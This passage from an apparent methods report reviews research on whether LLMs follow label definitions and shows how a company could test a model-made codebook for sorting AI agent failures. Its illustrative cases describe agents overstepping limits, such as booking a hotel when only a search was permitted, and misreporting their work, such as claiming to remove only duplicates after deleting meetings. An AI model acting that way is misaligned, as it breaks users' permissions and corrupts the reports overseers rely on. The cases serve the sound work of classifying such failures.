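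The swapped-label results in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied mathematics tutors) are harder to interpret, because the original names remained in the instructions and in some of the definitions, giving the models contradictory directions. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters sorted political events, such as threats and offers of aid. With the names swapped, the weighted F1 score was only 0.081 for a detailed codebook and 0.105 for a shorter one. With neutral labels, the scores were 0.519 and 0.566, though some of the original names remained there too.

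In the same study, the detailed codebook raised the average F1 score from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633. But on a smaller set of 312 examples, reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers, while accuracy hardly moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong.

### The concepts a model already has

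A model learns what people usually mean by a word before it sees a codebook. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how much this matters using nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and six datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, then measured how close in meaning the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

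The models first labeled comments using only the name of the concept. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts then corrected just 34.8% of their errors.

The definitions changed the models' answers, even when they were the wrong definitions. With narrow definitions of hate speech borrowed from other datasets, the models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions of toxicity, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so the company can't find a mismatch between a name and its definition by asking the raters how sure they are.

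The usual meaning of a word can interfere even when a model gives the right answer. In one experiment in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), a prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". Gemma-2-2B still scored "forest" above "hospital", but by a margin of 8.0 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 16.8 when the prompt redefined "class" instead. All 11 open models showed this interference on average. In three of the four types of redefinition, the interference was greater when the word's usual association was stronger.

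### Evidence from commercial models

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three smaller models in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* They measured GPT-4's performance with a correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On hate speech, GPT-4 scored 0.44 with correct definitions and 0.31 with completely wrong ones, so it could often reach the usual answer despite the definitions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 detected that the definitions contradicted the labels and declined to answer, which none of the smaller models did.

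Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested more recent models on digital logic problems. Seven of their 30 questions redefined a familiar symbol or component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six of the seven right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. One question defined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as behaving in the opposite way to a normal one, but Haiku 4.5 still used the normal behaviour.

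These results are much better than Mistral-7B's, but seven logic questions are a poor guide to how a model would sort incident reports. All three models also date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The other models in these studies are mostly small or old, and the newest in the audit by Mishra and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, came out in December 2024. Current models may well follow definitions more closely. The company can check this by running the test on the models it uses.

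### Testing a framework that has no correct answers

Nobody knows the correct category for each of the company's 100 reports, so the company can't measure accuracy with neutral labels. It can measure whether the answers change when the names disappear:

1. Replace each name with an arbitrary code, such as QX or VB. The names also appear in the exclusion rules ("choose Overreach") and the priority rule, so those need the codes too.
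2. Leave the definitions, the examples and the order of the categories as they are.
3. Have the same model sort the reports at least twice with each version, using a fresh session for every report.
4. Translate the codes back into names and calculate kappa for two named runs, two coded runs, and one of each.

Suppose two named runs again have a kappa of 0.66, but a named run and a coded run have a kappa of 0.40. With chance agreement at about 26%, the named runs agree on 75 reports, while the named and coded runs agree on about 56. If we treat the two kappas as independent, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is 0.08 to 0.44, so the names probably affect the answers.

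The kappa between two coded runs helps show how the names matter. Removing the names may just make the model guess more. Suppose a coded run answers as a named run would on a share f of the reports and guesses on the rest. The kappa between a named and a coded run would then be about f × 0.66, which equals 0.40 when f is about 0.61. Two coded runs would agree beyond chance only on reports where neither guessed, so their kappa would be about f² × 0.66, or 0.24.

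| Runs compared | If names change which category the model chooses | If removing names only adds guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two named | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One named, one coded | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two coded | About 0.66 | About 0.24 |

If two coded runs have a kappa near 0.66, the model is sorting consistently with both names and codes, but in different ways, and the company should look at the reports that changed category. Suppose most of them are in Lost Thread in the named runs and Misread Instruction in the coded runs, and they describe agents that left out something they never understood to be part of the task. The codebook supports Misread Instruction for these reports. The name "Lost Thread" is probably misleading the model, and some of the agreement between the named runs comes from a shared mistake. A name such as "Unfinished Step" might fit the definition better.

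If the kappa for two coded runs is nearer 0.24, the definitions may be too vague to use alone. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying a definition. A more accurate model can reduce the second kind but can't supply what the definition leaves out. But the kappa may be low only because the model finds it harder to keep track of four arbitrary codes. Asking the model to label the definitions themselves, as in the second of the seven tests, would help rule that out.

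Tai and Li suggest deciding between such explanations by reading five to ten documents for each pattern of errors. Without correct answers to compare against, the company could reach one of three conclusions. If the written rule clearly supports one answer, the raters who chose another made a mistake. If the rules are unclear or contradict each other, the codebook needs repair. If the answer depends on something the definition leaves open, somebody has to decide what the category should mean.

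A good name can convey something that a clumsy definition misses, so a gap between named and coded runs doesn't show that the named answers are worse, or that the four failures are made up. People also rely on more than the written rules. Tai and Li report that the original coders of the European summit statements reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

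A small gap is also limited evidence that the definitions decide the answers. If a definition reads "the agent gave an untrue account of its work", a model can think of lying without seeing the words "False Report". In the coded runs, it might then rely on the same everyday idea as in the named runs and overlook the finer rules.

The company can adapt the exclusion test to work without correct answers. It could take the reports that every run puts in Overreach, add a rule that Overreach doesn't apply if a report mentions a printer, and insert a harmless sentence about a printer into each report. The model should stop choosing Overreach when both changes are present and keep choosing it otherwise. This works whether or not Overreach was the right category originally.

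Swapping the labels can work in a similar way, starting from the stable answers in the coded runs. But no sensible codebook would define Overreach under the name Misread Instruction, so a model that doesn't comply may reasonably be treating the swap as a mistake. Neutral labels are closer to what a rater could face in practice.

### Checking the grounds for an answer

Another approach is to ask what evidence supports each answer. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a model can agree with human coders by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the construct. Pita calls such a model "theory-naive" because it never tests the conditions the construct's theory requires.

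The paper identifies three reasons why readers may be unable to see how a model got from a text to a category. The codebook may not list the construct's components, the model may not show which words support its judgement of each component, or there may be no stated rule for combining the judgements into a final answer. Pita's remedy is to split the construct into components, require a quotation from the text for each one, and combine the results by an explicit rule.

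For False Report, the model could state what the agent claimed to have done in each incident, what it did, and whether the claim contradicts the action. For the deleted calendar meetings, the model would quote both the agent's reply, which said it had removed only duplicates, and the record of the weekly meetings it deleted. These conflict, so the category under the priority rule is False Report. A run that chose False Report but quoted only the deletion would have the right category without enough evidence for it.

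The questions don't need to mention "False Report", and ordinary software can apply the priority rule to the answers. This removes the direct influence of the category's name. It also makes disagreements easier to trace. For example, two runs might find the same claim and the same action but differ on whether the claim conflicts with the action.

A quotation still doesn't prove that the model based its judgement on it, because a model can choose an answer first and find support afterwards. Splitting up the question can also change the result. Pita describes a study in which GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of several moral themes and found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as being about authority. In another study, GPT-4 saw all the themes at once and applied the authority label to far too many comments. The company should therefore treat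 the component questions as a new version of the codebook and measure their reliability separately.

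## Having the model produce examples and then classify them

Nobody knows the correct categories for the company's 100 reports, but the company can have the model write new cases whose intended categories are known. For each category, the tester asks for cases that belong in it and for near misses, which resemble it but belong elsewhere. New sessions of the model then sort the cases without seeing the intended categories.

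The model may mislabel its own example. But if it writes a case as an example of Overreach and a fresh session classifies it as Misread Instruction, either one of the sessions broke the codebook's rules or the rules allow both answers.

### Writing cases for Overreach

In the constructed example, the check could work like this:

1. Give the model the frozen codebook in a new session and ask for ten short reports that belong in Overreach. They shouldn't contain the category's name, the wording of its definition or the codebook's own examples.
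2. Ask for ten near misses, each with a note of the correct category and the rule that decides it.
3. Do the same for the other three categories, which makes 80 reports in total.
4. Remove the notes, then give each report to a new session along with the codebook.

The model might write this report for Overreach. A user asked the agent to find three hotels for a conference and list their prices. The agent listed them, booked the cheapest and told the user about the booking. The user had allowed only a search, and the agent's account was true, so Overreach is the correct category.

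In one near miss, the user asked the agent to book "the usual hotel", and the agent booked the one from the user's last trip, which cost twice as much as the one the user meant. Under the codebook, this is Misread Instruction because the agent misunderstood "the usual hotel", though it also looks like Overreach because nobody approved the extra cost.

Suppose the fresh sessions choose the intended category for 39 of the 40 examples but only 26 of the 40 near misses. They classify five of the ten near misses for Overreach as Overreach, and in all five the agent misunderstood something and spent too much. The model applied the user's permission only to actions, such as booking a hotel, when it wrote these cases, but also to their cost when it classified them. The definition mentions neither actions nor cost, so the company needs to add a rule.

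Sorting the company's own reports might never reveal this problem, because every run could put expensive misunderstandings under Overreach and the results would be consistent. Having the model write cases also lets the tester check a category that is empty in the sample.

Someone still has to read the mismatches to find out which session was wrong. In *UQ* (2025), a study of unsolved questions, models' ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them. This is at most weak evidence for trusting the second session, because the trend was noisy and the models that were better at answering weren't always better at checking.

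### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A model can define a concept well and still misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

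The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. It formally treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f*.

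The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then did three tasks:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
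| Classify: decide whether an example is valid | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate: write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it becomes valid or invalid | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the actual share of wrong answers. Classification was a yes-or-no question, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Doubling puts guessing at 1 and perfect performance at 0. Generating and editing have no such chance level, so those rates are ordinary error rates. (In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates printed above it average 0.55.)

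*CORE* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. After failing an exercise, a model could usually describe the concept behind it accurately when asked. A model's clear codebook is therefore weak evidence that the model can apply it.

### Why a model's own cases are easier

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a version of the generate-then-classify check. Nine models each wrote five valid and five invalid examples of every concept, or 320 examples per model. In a separate query, the same model judged whether each example was valid. The researchers doubled the share of mismatches to get an incoherence score, where 0 means no mismatches and 1 means as many as expected by chance. The score ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.22.

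Seven of the nine models also did the classification task, which used examples from other sources:

| Model | Failure rate on examples from other sources | Incoherence on its own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 |

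Five of the seven models did far better on their own examples. The comparison is rough, because the first column measures disagreement with people's labels and the second measures disagreement with what the model intended.

The psychological biases show one reason for the difference. When the models wrote examples of these biases, experts rejected 0% to 27% of them, depending on the model. When the models looked for the same biases in real Reddit posts, they disagreed with the experts' majority label 31% to 41% of the time. The writer of an example can choose a situation that makes the bias obvious. Incident reports are more like the Reddit posts, in which people describe a quarrel without arranging the facts to fit a definition.

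A model may also write only some of the kinds of case it would accept. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that can generate every answer it considers valid and never generates any other. The generate-then-classify check tests only the second half. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found failures in the first half. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging whether answers were acceptable in one kind of task, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower at listing the acceptable answers. Both also had a large gap on code. Similarly, a model might write ten Overreach cases about unauthorised purchases and none about reading private files, even if it would classify both as Overreach.

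The same background knowledge can also lead the model to miss a faulty definition in both sessions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers introduced errors into standard definitions and asked models to find them. In 69 definitions, every model missed the error. One of these no longer said that an interaction was between a user and a system, and the models apparently filled in the missing part themselves. If the company accidentally shortened the definition of Overreach to "the agent did more", a model could probably still write sensible cases and sort them as intended.

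The company can make the check harder by having an employee or another developer's model write 80 more cases, then asking the original model to sort both sets. If it does much worse on the new set, its score on its own cases mostly shows that they were easy. The company could also give the model a real report and ask it to change a single fact so that the report moves from Overreach to Misread Instruction. The edited report would keep the untidy details that an invented case would leave out.

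### Why coherence and accuracy come apart

DeepSeek-R1 classified its own examples differently from how it had intended them only about 2% of the time, but it got 39% of the generation tasks wrong. Both can be true because incoherence measures only whether a model applies the same concept when it produces an example and when it classifies it. A model that used lines of five, eight and five syllables for haiku, instead of five, seven and five, could write a hundred such poems and classify every one as a haiku. Its incoherence would be 0 even though every poem was wrong.

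Suppose a model makes mistakes in 20% of the cases it writes and 20% of the cases it judges. With yes-or-no answers, a mismatch occurs only when exactly one of the two steps is wrong. If the mistakes always coincide, there are no mismatches. If they are independent, 32% of the cases are mismatches, and if they never coincide, 40% are. A high mismatch rate therefore proves that the model makes mistakes, but a model can make many mistakes and still have a low mismatch rate.

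The paper's other automatic test ranked the models differently. Each model wrote and answered new questions about a concept, wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded both versions. On the doubled scale, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66, despite its incoherence of 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower failure rate, 0.36, but a higher incoherence, 0.61. Both tests rely on the model's own judgement, so the difference between them isn't simply that one measures coherence and the other truth. Finding a subtle error in an answer is probably also harder than recognising a valid example.

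### Criticism of the Potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so people may also fail some of these tasks after giving a correct definition. The critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but nobody measured how often people fail.

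Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they counted a model as having passed the keystone only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Performance on later questions was only modestly better under this stricter requirement. They also published examples of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But selected examples can't replace a human baseline, so the claim that no human would fail in this way remains unproven.

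The critic also halves all the failure rates, thinking that the doubling inflates them. Halving correctly turns the classification rate back into an ordinary error rate. But the researchers never doubled the generation and editing rates, so the post's figure of 20% for each should be 40%.

The missing baseline matters less for the company, which doesn't need to know whether a model understands Overreach as a person would. The company can also easily get its own baseline by having one employee write cases and the other sort them. If the employees produce as many mismatches as the model, the codebook is a more likely cause than the model.

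### Results from newer models

The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In later research, the gap between knowing and applying varies widely with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to apply this knowledge to the characters' behaviour. On another benchmark, the tested models' gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points.

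The closest follow-up to the Potemkin study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which has the same lead author. It covers ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models named 491 concepts behind questions from five benchmarks. In each of 12 tests, a model wrote something that had to have a certain property, then judged it in a separate call. The researchers measured how often the judgement matched the required property and corrected for guessing with the kappa formula, but based the chance level on the number of possible answers.

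The average adjusted score was 0.89 when models judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. Mistral Large did worst on the invalid examples, confirming that they were invalid only 28% of the time, well below chance. In another test, models had to give a correct answer with a key step missing from the reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. Their average score was −0.08, about what guessing would produce.

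The scores for valid and invalid examples average 0.78, the same as the adjusted score equivalent to an incoherence of 0.22 in the first study. The two studies used different concepts and instructions, so this match doesn't show that models failed to improve. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence in the first study but scored near the maximum on several tests in the second. The wording of the request and the choice of concepts evidently affect the scores a great deal.

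In ten of the 12 tests, the consistent answer was always "yes". Even for invalid examples, the question was whether the text was an invalid example, so a model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated a tendency to say "yes" from real consistency. The company avoids this problem by having the fresh sessions choose from the whole list of categories. With four categories and "None of these", the chance level is 0.2, so the invented results above give adjusted scores of 0.97 for the examples and 0.56 for the near misses.

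### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models that score higher on this check are also safer. They used 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations and clinicians had confirmed as real errors. In one, the system didn't ask enough about a patient's fainting episode and left out advice on checking blood sugar at home. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers measured how many of the relevant mistakes the model repeated. They then compared this with the model's self-consistency on the concept, allowing for its accuracy on medical exam questions.

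More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so a model whose adjusted score was 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The p-value was 0.036, using standard errors that allow for similarities within each model and each concept.

The result depends on comparing models with one another. Within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was not detectably more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts it used most consistently. The analysis had 440 model-concept pairs but only about nine models, which could differ in many other ways. The result also depends heavily on the test with the missing reasoning step. Without that test, the coefficient was 0.617 (p = 0.236).

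This is too little evidence to conclude that consistency makes a model worse. But it doesn't support the idea that more consistent models are more accurate, so the company shouldn't choose its raters by this score alone.

### Majority votes and repeated errors

"Self-consistency" also has an older meaning. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used it to name a method for improving a model's answers to reasoning problems. The model works through a problem several times, and the method selects the most common final answer. This helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, but it can hurt when a wrong answer is more common. Suppose a report could belong in either of two categories and each run has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. The majority of 15 independent runs will be right about 79% of the time. If each run has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right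 about 21% of the time.

Some methods instead treat agreement between runs as a sign that the answer is true. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe one, SelfCheckGPT, which treats disagreement between samples as a sign that the model has invented a fact. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such mistakes are. They took a model's single most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at random. If the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing as it did, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In larger models, therefore, repeating the question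 would miss a greater share of the mistakes.

The researchers then tested methods for detecting errors in four models. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. A method based on how much the sampled answers varied scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary. More surprisingly, methods that used the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed above chance.

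A second model helped because different models often made different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be this low partly because the Llama model is five times larger and probably more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies in which frontier models often made highly correlated mistakes, so agreement between current models may be weaker evidence than the 9.6% figure suggests.

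Recent models also normally give consistent answers. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of questions. If the company's 60 model runs all agree on most reports, their agreement doesn't show which answers are right.

The company should therefore check some of the unanimous answers as well as the disputed ones. An employee could pick 30 unanimous answers at random and compare each with the codebook. If all 30 follow it, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the unanimous answers break its rules.

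## Asking for the framework again and comparing the groupings

The company's four categories of failure came from a single answer, and another user asking the same question could get a different list. If the model divides failures by cause in one session and by stage of the task in the next, the company's categories are only one of several sets the model could have produced.

The names alone don't show whether this has happened. Suppose a fresh session offers Wrong Target, Unauthorised Action, Unfinished Work and Misleading Account. All four names are new, but the same reports may still end up together. Two frameworks can also use the same name for different groups, for example if both contain Overreach but only one counts overspending as Overreach. The tester therefore needs to compare the frameworks' partitions, meaning how each one divides a set of cases into groups, regardless of the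 groups' names. To do this, the tester has a rater sort the same cases with both frameworks.

### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index compares the two frameworks by counting the pairs of cases that are grouped together in both. Kappa doesn't work here because it requires knowing which category in one framework corresponds to which in the other.

Suppose framework A sorts eight cases into {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7,8}, while framework B sorts them into {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6,7,8}. Only case 3 has moved. The calculation goes like this:

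1. Eight cases form 28 pairs. A puts seven of them together, and so does B.
2. Five pairs are together in both: 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and the three pairs among 6, 7 and 8.
3. By chance, we would expect 7 × 7 / 28, or 1.75 pairs, to be together in both.
4. The maximum is the average of the two totals from the first step, which is 7.

The index is (5 − 1.75) / (7 − 1.75), or 0.62. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

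Kappa and the index are not interchangeable, though. If we match the groups by eye, A and B agree on seven of the eight cases, which gives a kappa of 0.81. The index is lower because moving one case changes four pairs. The usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial", would therefore be too strict for the index.

The index is also lower when one framework is coarser than the other. Suppose framework C merges A's first two groups, giving {1,2,3,4,5} and {6,7,8}. C never separates two cases that A puts together, but its index with A is only 0.56, lower than B's. The tester should also check the full table of overlaps between groups, which would show that C is A with two groups merged.

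Raters are also inconsistent even when the framework stays the same. The two runs in the earlier table of 100 reports both used the original four failures, and they had a kappa of 0.66 but an adjusted Rand index of only 0.48. Comparing one run using the original framework with one run using a new framework would therefore give an index of about 0.48 even if the two frameworks meant exactly the same thing. The company could reduce this noise by sorting the reports ten times with each framework and using the most common answer for each report.

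### What happens when models repeat the request

Models' lists of themes can change a lot between sessions. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked three questions about them ten times each. One question asked for the top five reasons customers give feedback. The researchers measured theme churn, which is 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with only one in common have a churn of 0.8.

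Average churn was 0.765 when the model read all the records at once, and 0.841 when it analysed ten batches of 100 and then combined the results. The researchers had tried three prompts, one of which asked for standard labels and stable boundaries, and used the one with the least churn, so careless instructions don't seem to explain the churn.

These figures may overstate how much the model's groupings changed. Software matched themes by how close their names were in meaning, so it could fail to match two themes that covered the same records under dissimilar names. A top-five list can also change when the fifth and sixth themes are nearly tied, even if the model groups the records identically each time.

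In a third arrangement, an agent using the same model consulted a stored taxonomy, with each record's categories already assigned. Churn fell to 0.104, and the counts for matching themes didn't change. This is a good practical reason to save a framework instead of asking for a new one every month. But the stability came from storing the categories, so it doesn't show that a model would produce the same ones if asked again.

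Nakashima and colleagues had their five models build whole taxonomies repeatedly. Using all eight of their datasets would have cost about $2,300, so they used only the cheapest, the 81 cases of inconsistent results from code-checking tools. Each model built five taxonomies with TnT-LLM and five with CLIMB, the cheaper method that starts by grouping similar cases.

The researchers scored every taxonomy against the human-made one. Category recall, from 0 to 1, is the share of the human categories that have a close match by name. Structural similarity, out of 100, also takes into account how the categories are arranged. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores:

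| Model | Recall, TnT-LLM | Recall, CLIMB | Structure, TnT-LLM | Structure, CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.079 | 0.105 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.080 | 0.027 | 21.9 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Recall changed fairly little between runs, but the structure of TnT-LLM's taxonomies changed more. In the main experiment, CLIMB beat TnT-LLM on structural similarity for this dataset by 59.3 to 52.0. For four of the five models, the gap between TnT-LLM runs was larger than this 7.3-point difference, so a comparison based on one run of one model could easily have favored TnT-LLM.

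CLIMB's structure was steadier than TnT-LLM's for all five models, which Nakashima and colleagues attribute to its use of clustering and fewer model calls. But CLIMB was worse for sorting on this dataset, since raters agreed with its categories less than with TnT-LLM's.

The table doesn't directly answer the company's question, because nobody compared the runs with one another. Two taxonomies can both score 52 against the human one and still differ from each other, because each can depart from it in different ways. A wide gap between scores shows that the runs differed, but they may also differ when the gap is narrow. The company would need to sort the same cases with each taxonomy and calculate the index for every pair of runs.

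### Different models and the same interviews

Asking a different model is a harder test, because different models have different habits. In the codebook study by Tamme and colleagues, all eight models worked from the same interviews and the same instructions to use as few well-separated codes as would cover the material. GPT-4.1's codebooks averaged 15 codes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's averaged 25.

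Using more codes didn't reliably cover more of the material. DeepSeek left about 34% of passages uncoded, whereas Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 22 codes, left about 25% uncoded.

The models also divided the subject of workload differently. Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of the workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had three codes, covering how intense and sustainable the workload was, how people prioritised and shared out tasks, and how often they had to switch between tasks. Both codebooks might be useful, but they would produce different reports from the same interviews. For example, an organisation could count complaints about working hours with Opus's codebook and complaints about switching tasks with GPT-4.1's.

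For each code, the models had to state whether its instances could be put in order, as with low, medium and high satisfaction, and they disagreed about this too. On the theme of team check-ins, DeepSeek treated 9% of its codes as ordered and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 88% as ordered. On employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes as ordered, while DeepSeek treated none of its 27 as ordered. An analyst using Haiku's codebook might report trends in the level of something that an analyst using DeepSeek's would record only as present or absent.

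Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of these differences might also have appeared between two sessions of the same model. Tamme and colleagues list having models create codebooks repeatedly as a priority for further work.

### Confabulation as arbitrary output

Research on factual errors can help us think about answers that change between sessions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate it. For example, a model repeatedly asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answer KRAS G12D.

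The definition deliberately leaves out errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from its training text. The researchers think these errors have different causes and need different remedies.

Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of an answer varies. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten answers in most experiments).
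2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group will do.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

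Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, biology and simple mathematics, using models that are now old. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, a random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right one about 79% of the time. For entropy based on exact wording, the figure was 69%. Semantic entropy did better because it ignores differences in phrasing. Comparing partitions rather than category names has the same advantage.

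### Stable errors and several right answers

Like other methods based on how much answers vary, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the repeated answers with the same meaning were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

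Training may make this problem worse. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that models trained to match human preferences gave ten answers that all meant the same thing on 40% of TruthfulQA questions. Before that training, the rate for one model, Qwen3-14B, was 1%. The 40% figure depends heavily on how the software judges whether answers match, since another way of grouping them raised it to 79%.

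Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy when a question has one right answer. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 versions of the question with trivial changes in wording. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers matched. A much weaker model, Falcon-7B, gave the same answer every time for 20 people and was right about one of them.

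Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error, because good answers to them vary. A model that knows ten desert animals and names each equally often has the same entropy as one that picks evenly among ten wrong answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 539 questions so that each had a version with one right answer, a version with several, and an ambiguous version with a key detail missing. They scored each method by how well it identified unreliable answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer but 0.429 on those with several.

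The ambiguous questions caused a different problem, because models hardly ever asked what a question meant. They usually picked one reading and answered as if it were the only one, so their answers looked more certain than they should have. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) had already found that methods of this kind do little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

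The question "Why do agents fail at office tasks?" has many reasonable answers and is also ambiguous, because "why" could refer to the agent's mistake, the design of the software or the user's unclear request. If the model always assumes it means the agent's mistake, ten sessions may produce ten similar frameworks, and the company won't notice that it could have asked about the software or the request instead.

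An older experiment shows that a consistent answer may not be the only valid one. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 could be followed by 19 under one permitted rule and by 15 under another. The models gave the next number in one session and the rule in another. The two answers matched 67% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Random choices among the valid answers would have matched 8.5% to 15% of the time.

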